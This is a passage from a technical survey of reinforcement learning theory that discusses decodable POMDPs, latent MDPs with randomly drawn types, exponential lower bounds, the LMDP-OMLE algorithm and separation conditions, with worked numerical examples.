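Training in a simulator that shows the hidden state removes the exponential factor. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that an algorithm from 2024 can use such a simulator to find a good policy for an agent that doesn't see the state, in time and samples polynomial in S, A, O and H. The paper also notes that exact decodability is not always realistic. For example, no window of lights makes the agent certain that the machine in the last section still works. Dobson and colleagues use "decodability" for a weaker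 condition, that a guess of the state from the current observation is right with some fixed probability. Under this condition, their planner for known POMDPs needs to store only about (log K)² bits, where K is the largest of H, S, A and O. Whether fewer bits would be enough is an open question.

### A type drawn at random

In a latent MDP, each episode takes place in one of M MDPs, drawn at random at the start, and the agent isn't told which. The MDPs share the same S visible states and A actions but differ in their transitions and rewards. Suppose a treatment works 80% of the time for one type of patient and 20% of the time for another, and both types are equally common. After one success, the agent should be 80% sure that the patient is of the first type, and after two successes, 94% sure.

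An agent that knows all M MDPs can plan with these beliefs. *RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) notes that planning on a grid of beliefs takes time exponential in M but not in H, and that the best policy without memory earns at least 1/M of the best possible reward.

A latent MDP is a POMDP whose hidden state consists of the type and the visible state. With M types and S visible states, it has MS hidden states but only S observations, so single observations can't satisfy the revealing condition. Sequences of observations may distinguish the types, but the learner doesn't know in advance which actions produce informative sequences.

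Kwon and colleagues proved that learning can take a number of episodes exponential in M, the number of types. Their construction has M steps and a secret code with one correct action per step. An action that doesn't let the agent continue sends it to a dead end, where it stays without reward. The table shows the case M = 3.

| Type | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the correct action continues | Only the correct action continues | The correct action earns 1 |
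| 2 | Every action continues | Only wrong actions continue | No reward |
| 3 | Only wrong actions continue | Only the correct action continues | No reward |

Whatever the agent does, exactly one of the three types sends it to the dead end at step 1, and exactly one of the remaining two does so at step 2. The agent therefore reaches the dead end with probability 1/3 at step 1 and, if it gets past that step, 1/2 at step 2. Because these probabilities are the same for every action, the agent learns nothing about the code from how often it reaches the dead end. It earns a reward only if it plays the whole code and the type is 1. With A actions and M types, the learner has to try the A^M sequences one by one, which is 64 sequences for four actions and three types, and about a million for four actions and ten types.

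If each step is a small tree of visible states, the agent has about SA/M choices per step instead of A. With random rewards at the end, the lower bound becomes a constant times

(SA/M)^M / ε²

episodes. For S = 30, A = 4, M = 3 and ε = 0.1, that is 6.4 million, before constants.

The construction needs as many types as there are choices to hide, so it doesn't show that learning is exponential in H when M is small. Kwon and colleagues proved that it isn't when the types have no randomness. If the same action in the same situation leads to different results under different types, each result rules out at least one type. An agent therefore has to remember at most M − 1 informative events, along with its current state. Their algorithm explores all these combinations in about H(SA)^M episodes, up to factors that depend on M.

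### Learning without identifying the type

With random transitions and rewards, one event rarely rules out a type, and the learner may not be sure which type it faced even after the episode ends. It can still learn how the types behave by looking at several events in the same episode.

Suppose every patient responds to the treatment with probability 0.5. With one dose per patient, the results look the same as when half the patients respond with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2. Two doses per patient separate these cases, because both doses work for 25% of patients in the first case and 34% in the second. A different mixture, in which 9/13 of patients respond with probability 0.3 and 4/13 with probability 0.95, matches the 0.8 and 0.2 mixture for one dose and for two. Distinguishing these two mixtures takes three doses per patient, because all three work for about 28% of patients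 in the new mixture and 26% in the earlier one. In general, two mixtures of M types can agree on every combination of fewer than d = 2M − 1 events, and d appears in the general upper bound.

Kwon, Mannor and colleagues (2024), in *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable*, proved that bound, which answered a question left open in 2021. Their algorithm, LMDP-OMLE, modifies the OMLE algorithm from the last section:

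1. Run some episodes with uniformly random actions, and keep every latent MDP whose likelihood is close to the highest.
2. Look for a policy without memory for which two of the remaining models predict clearly different episodes. If there is none, stop and return the best history-dependent policy of any remaining model.
3. Otherwise, add this policy to a collection of test policies. Run episodes that switch from one test policy to another at up to d chosen steps, sometimes with a random action at the switch, and that end with random actions. Do this for every combination that includes the new policy.
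4. Discard the models whose likelihood has fallen too far below the highest, and return to step 2.

Switching between test policies lets the learner reach up to d particular states in the same episode, even if no single policy visits them all. Memoryless policies are enough for the search, because two models that agree closely on all of them also nearly agree on every policy that uses the history.

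Each new test policy at least doubles the highest probability so far of getting from one state to another in a given number of steps, for at least one type and one pair of states. A probability can double only a limited number of times before it reaches 1, so the algorithm must stop. The proof works even though the learner never finds out which type the improvement concerned.

For a constant number of types and H > 2M, the number of episodes is at most about

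(M⁴S⁶A⁴H⁷)^(2M−1) · M⁴H²/ε²,

up to logarithms and the number of unknown parameters. This is polynomial in S, A and H for fixed M, but the powers are enormous. With two types, 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and ε = 1, it gives about 10^60 episodes, while the lower bound is on the order of 400. Treating every history as a state gives a better bound until episodes are very roughly 40 steps long. The theorem therefore shows that the cost need not be exponential in H, but it can't guide an experiment. Kwon and colleagues left open the correct exponent, and whether an algorithm can also keep regret low while it learns.

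### What separation buys

If the types behave very differently, the agent can work out which one it faces and then act as in an ordinary MDP. Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, call the types δ-strongly separated if, for every state and action, the next-state distributions of any two types differ by at least δ. They measure the difference by half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. After W steps, the most likely type is then wrong with probability at most

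M · e^(−δ²(W−1)/2).

For 10 types and an error of at most 0.1, about 38 steps are enough if δ = 0.5 and about 920 if δ = 0.1.

If the M types are separated by δ and each episode lasts H steps, with H at least about (10 log(MS/(εδ)) + C)/δ² for a constant C, a version of OMLE learns a policy within ε of the best in about M²S⁴A²H⁴/ε² episodes, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The number of types no longer appears as an exponent. For 10 types, 10 states, 4 actions, δ = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and episodes of about 300 steps, the bound is roughly 10^19 episodes. Without the separation assumption, the bound is a number with more than 560 digits.

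Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn all δ-separated latent MDPs with polynomially many episodes unless the episode length H is at least a constant times log(M/ε)/δ². They start from a hard latent MDP, add a noisy signal to every step, and split each type into many subtypes with slightly different signals. Any two subtypes differ by δ, so the separation condition holds, but together the subtypes of one original type produce almost the same signals over H steps as those of another.

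Separation also affects how many episodes are needed. Suppose the first N steps always determine the type exactly, whatever the starting state and policy. This is a special kind of decodable POMDP in which the factor A^N disappears if H ≥ 2N, leaving a polynomial number of episodes. If H = 2N − n, some examples with n types still need about A^(n−1) episodes. For A = 4 and N = 10, this lower bound is about 256 episodes at H = 15 and 65,536 at H = 11.

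Planning remains hard even when the learner knows every type. For δ-separated types, the algorithm of Chen and colleagues takes about (SA)^(2 log(M/ε)/δ²) operations. They proved that a polynomial-time method would imply P = NP. They also proved a nearly matching lower bound on the running time, but it assumes the exponential time hypothesis, which the 2026 refutations would rule out.

A learner that finds out the type at the end of each episode, for example because a laboratory result arrives after treatment, needs no separation between the types. It keeps separate counts for each type and adds a bonus for rarely tried actions. By the 2021 regret bound, about H³S²MA/ε² episodes are enough. For S = 10 states, A = 4 actions, H = 20 steps and ε = 1, that is 6.4 million episodes for M = 2 types and 32 million for M = 10. Kwon and colleagues also ran experiments with seven types in which the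 learner had to infer the type. When it started from a good model, it did as well as a learner that was told the type, but when it started from a poor one, it got stuck with a worse policy.

Recent work studies special cases. *Near-Optimal Clustering in Mixture of Markov Chains* (2025) studies how to group recorded runs by type when the agent takes no actions. *Latent Order Bandits* (2026) considers a single visible state. Earlier methods for that case assumed that the learner already knew the average reward of every action for every type, while this paper assumes only that the type determines how the actions rank, or part of the ranking.

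### Early cues and lasting types

A short memory fails when a cue matters much later. In the T-maze, m has to grow with the length of the corridor, and no m is large enough to capture the driver's risk from old ice. A regular decision process needs only a few automaton states in both cases.

If the agent can see its position, the T-maze is also a latent MDP with two types, one for each possible goal location. The number of episodes needed to learn it is then polynomial in the length of the corridor, although the degree is very high. The enemy corridor doesn't fit this description because its mode changes during the episode, but a small automaton can still track the mode.

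A finite automaton is an awkward way to represent a random type that persists. Suppose there are two types of patient and three treatments, and each treatment's chance of success depends on the type. The belief about a patient's type depends on how often each treatment has succeeded and failed. After 20 rounds of treatment there are 53,130 possible combinations of these counts, and in general each gives a different belief, so an exact automaton needs a state for each. If treatment continues indefinitely, no finite automaton is exact. Many of these states also have almost the same future, so the distinguishability μ is tiny. A latent MDP can represent the same problem with one visible state and two types.

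A type that can change during the episode is again a problem, because describing it with fixed types can take many of them. The machine from the last section may wear out at any of 20 steps or not at all, so it needs 21 fixed types. The general upper bound for latent MDPs assumes H > 2M, so it no longer applies.
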